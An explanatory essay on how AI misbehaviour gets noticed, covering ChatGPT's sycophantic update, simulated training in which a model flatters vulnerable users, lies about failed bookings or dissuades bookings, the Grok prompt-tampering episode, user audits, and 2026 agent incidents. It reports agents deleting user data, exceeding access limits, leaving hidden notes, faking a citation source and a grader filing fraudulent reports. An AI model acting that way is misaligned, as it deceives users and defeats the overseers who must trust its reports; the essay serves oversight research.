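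Before the release, the update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company had also tried it on a small number of users, whose ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results from users. None of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy.

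The problem came out within days of the update reaching everyone. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, mentions that several journalists had contacted him about the story by 30 April. OpenAI had already changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and begun restoring the old version on Monday.

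Presumably, the users in the trial were almost as perceptive as the ones who complained. But ratings measure whether people like an answer, and the average rating can stay high while a minority is alarmed. A public complaint needs only one person with a convincing screenshot. The person who pretended to have an eating disorder was also deliberately testing ChatGPT, which few users do when they want advice.

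ChatGPT's sudden turn to flattery is the best real example of users catching something that a developer's tests missed. It was also fairly easy to catch, because people could compare ChatGPT with what it had been like a week earlier, and some of the flattery was absurd. OpenAI thanked the users who spoke up, but it was also watching internal signals, so it is hard to say how much the complaints alone achieved.

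Users were much less successful against ordinary flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before this update, and newer models still flatter people. A company that increased flattery a little each month might never provoke a backlash.

### When ratings reward the problem

Users' ratings may have helped cause the sycophancy. The April update added a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it's unclear how much the ratings contributed.

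Ratings can reward steering that most users never see. Suppose, for example, that 2% of users are vulnerable and give a thumbs-up to 80% of bad advice but only 50% of good advice. Everyone else gives a thumbs-up to 10% of bad advice and 60% of good advice.

| What the assistant does | Approval among vulnerable users | Approval among others | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 50% | 60% | 59.8% |
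| Gives everyone bad advice | 80% | 10% | 11.4% |
| Gives only vulnerable users bad advice | 80% | 60% | 60.4% |

Training on these ratings favours the last assistant. Its average approval is 0.6 points higher than the honest assistant's, so a developer watching the average would see a slight improvement.

Williams and colleagues found this kind of targeting in their experiment with simulated users. They tried to fix it by mixing standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

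They also tried using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In one test, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped most of the lying, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

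That is arguably worse for user oversight, because a traveller who has changed his mind may never suspect anything, while one with no ticket eventually finds out he was lied to.

These simulations can't show how often real training goes wrong. Paid evaluators should be somewhat safer than users as a source of ratings. A model usually has no information about the evaluator who will rate its answer, so it can't learn to tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses.

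Developers can also use people's reactions as clues without training on them. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI had AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood had worsened, then look for anything ChatGPT had done wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others.

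In one case, ChatGPT wrote an Excel macro that deleted entire rows without asking whether the user wanted that, and the user was annoyed to find all their data gone. In some other cases, the AI models identified faults that users didn't seem to have noticed.

Doubling the odds helps, but only about as much as the user reports in the base-rate example. The AI models that read the conversations still have to do most of the detecting. OpenAI found that its newer models were better at this, with GPT-5 beating o3 and o1. But a search that starts from unhappy users is likely to miss flattery, because flattery makes people happier.

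### Grok and "white genocide"

Users had a much easier case to catch when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X for a few hours on 14 May 2025. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked about a player's statistics and got a reply about "white genocide".

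xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that the change had bypassed its normal review. When one user asked about the obsession, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, as SpaceDaily reports. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one roughly matched xAI's.

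Users caught the change to Grok's instructions because Grok brought up South Africa even in answers about baseball, and they could see that the topic didn't belong there without knowing anything about the country. Grok's replies were also public, so people could immediately see that others were getting them too. If the new instruction had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, users would have had to judge whether those answers were slanted, which people do much less reliably.

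Exposure also didn't prevent the next failure. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Two months later, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had to remove another instruction, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

### Users as auditors

Users sometimes test an algorithm together rather than only complain about it. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, collected 15 cases in which people investigated an algorithm after noticing something odd in everyday use.

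In September 2020, for example, a Twitter user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's automatic preview left out the colleague. He swapped their positions in the picture and got the same result. Other users then tried pictures of the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama, and the preview showed McConnell. When someone suggested that the cropping algorithm might be responding to McConnell's red tie, a user swapped the two men's ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter had tested the algorithm for bias before using it. After the users' tests, the company promised to rely on it less.

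Users can find such problems because they use a product in ways its makers didn't think of. Shen and colleagues cite a company that spent months looking for racial and gender bias in its image captions. It learned only after the release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

The cases don't show how often users succeed. The study's researchers started with well-known examples and searched the news and social media for more, so the collection couldn't include problems that nobody noticed. The "everyday users" were also often experts. Going by the paper's descriptions, researchers or people who worked in technology started nine of the 15 investigations.

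Publicity is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Owners of small businesses suspected the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to buy ads. They attracted wide attention and filed nearly 700 lawsuits, but never proved it. Booking.com users noticed that a hotel got 2.5 out of 10 even if they gave it the lowest mark for everything. They were right, but hardly anyone outside the site paid attention. Booking.com later changed its ratings.

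Shen and colleagues distinguish problems that one example can prove from problems that require a comparison. One picture was enough to show that Google Photos had labelled Black people "gorillas". To show that a search engine displays ads about arrest records more often next to names common among Black people, someone has to search for many names and compare the results.

The Grok replies were the first kind of problem. Most steering is the second kind, because a single recommendation of an expensive flight is little evidence of steering. Twitter's users could at least compare results in public on the same algorithm. Users of an AI assistant can share transcripts, but other people may get different answers, because the answers may depend on what the assistant remembers about each user.

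### Who noticed the incidents of 2026?

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. Several cases of agents misbehaving became public in 2026, and ordinary users were seldom the first to notice the problems.

| Incident | Who seems to have noticed first |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 deleted files and databases | Users |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | The wiki's administrator |
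| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | Hugging Face |
| An agent spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | OpenAI, more than two months later |

The deleted files are the clearest case of users catching a problem. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) says multiple developers reported losing data this way. OpenAI had warned of the risk beforehand.

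In May, AI agents that were supposed only to read the internet discovered that they could also write to a German wiki. They began leaving messages for each other and continued even after the administrator started deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). Outside researchers later identified about 17,000 edits that the agents had probably made.

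Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. The company said publicly that it had stayed silent because the incident resembled others it had already shared (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

Scientific American reports that Hugging Face discovered the July attack with the help of its own AI and announced it before OpenAI admitted responsibility. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner (Fortune, 2026).

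By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents. Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Several occurred while the company was training or testing models, so there were no ordinary users to notice them.

People outside the company don't always notice either, even when an agent affects them. SiliconANGLE reports that after the wiki incident, OpenAI was still notifying others its models had affected less seriously.

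Some of the behaviour would also have been hard for a user to spot. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes a model that had solved a problem by itself but needed a web source to cite, so it uploaded a file and cited that. Someone who checked the citation might well have taken the file for a real source. During training, another model left notes for its future self to "be transparent only if asked".

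These incidents are a poor sample of misaligned behaviour, since most come from one company that chose to publish them. They mainly involve agents breaking rules rather than assistants giving slanted advice. Still, the people who noticed first had usually suffered visible damage, whether or not they were using the model.

### What outsiders can add

Outside auditors can make comparisons that a single user can't. Shen, DeVos and colleagues describe one method, in which auditors create fake accounts with different characteristics and check whether the system treats them differently.

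An auditor would need only about 170 conversations with each type of user to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between well-off and poor users in the flight-booking experiment (64% versus 49%). So few are enough because the auditor records what the assistant recommends and doesn't rely on users to notice anything.

But an auditor has to decide what to compare. If she varies the users' wealth but the assistant is responding to their loneliness, she will find nothing. Ordinary users can help by reporting odd answers, which give her something to test.

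Independent monitors collect cases from many sources, which can reveal patterns that aren't visible in a single incident. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has catalogued 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone, according to its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The catalogue includes only documented cases, so it can't show how many others there were.

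Reporting schemes deal with what happens after someone has found a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for flaws in AI systems, legal protection for people who investigate them in good faith, and a way to pass reports on to every developer whose system might have the same flaw. Software companies already have similar arrangements for security bugs.

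A standard report could include the exact prompts and evidence that the problem recurs. Asking for these details should reduce false alarms, the main weakness of users' reports, but it would also discourage people who have only a vague suspicion. The problem may also not be reproducible if the answer depended on the user's history. Some schemes pay for reports, including one that Twitter started for algorithmic bias in 2021. Shen and colleagues warn that payment might weaken people's existing motivation to investigate.

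All these outsiders depend on developers for access and information. In September 2026, OpenAI published its own voluntary framework for disclosing incidents, but the industry has no common standard.

Automated monitors inside companies can read far more than any outsider, but they also make mistakes. When one of OpenAI's agents bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, the AI model grading its work marked some of the responses as correct. Forlini also describes an incident from 6 October in which the grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.
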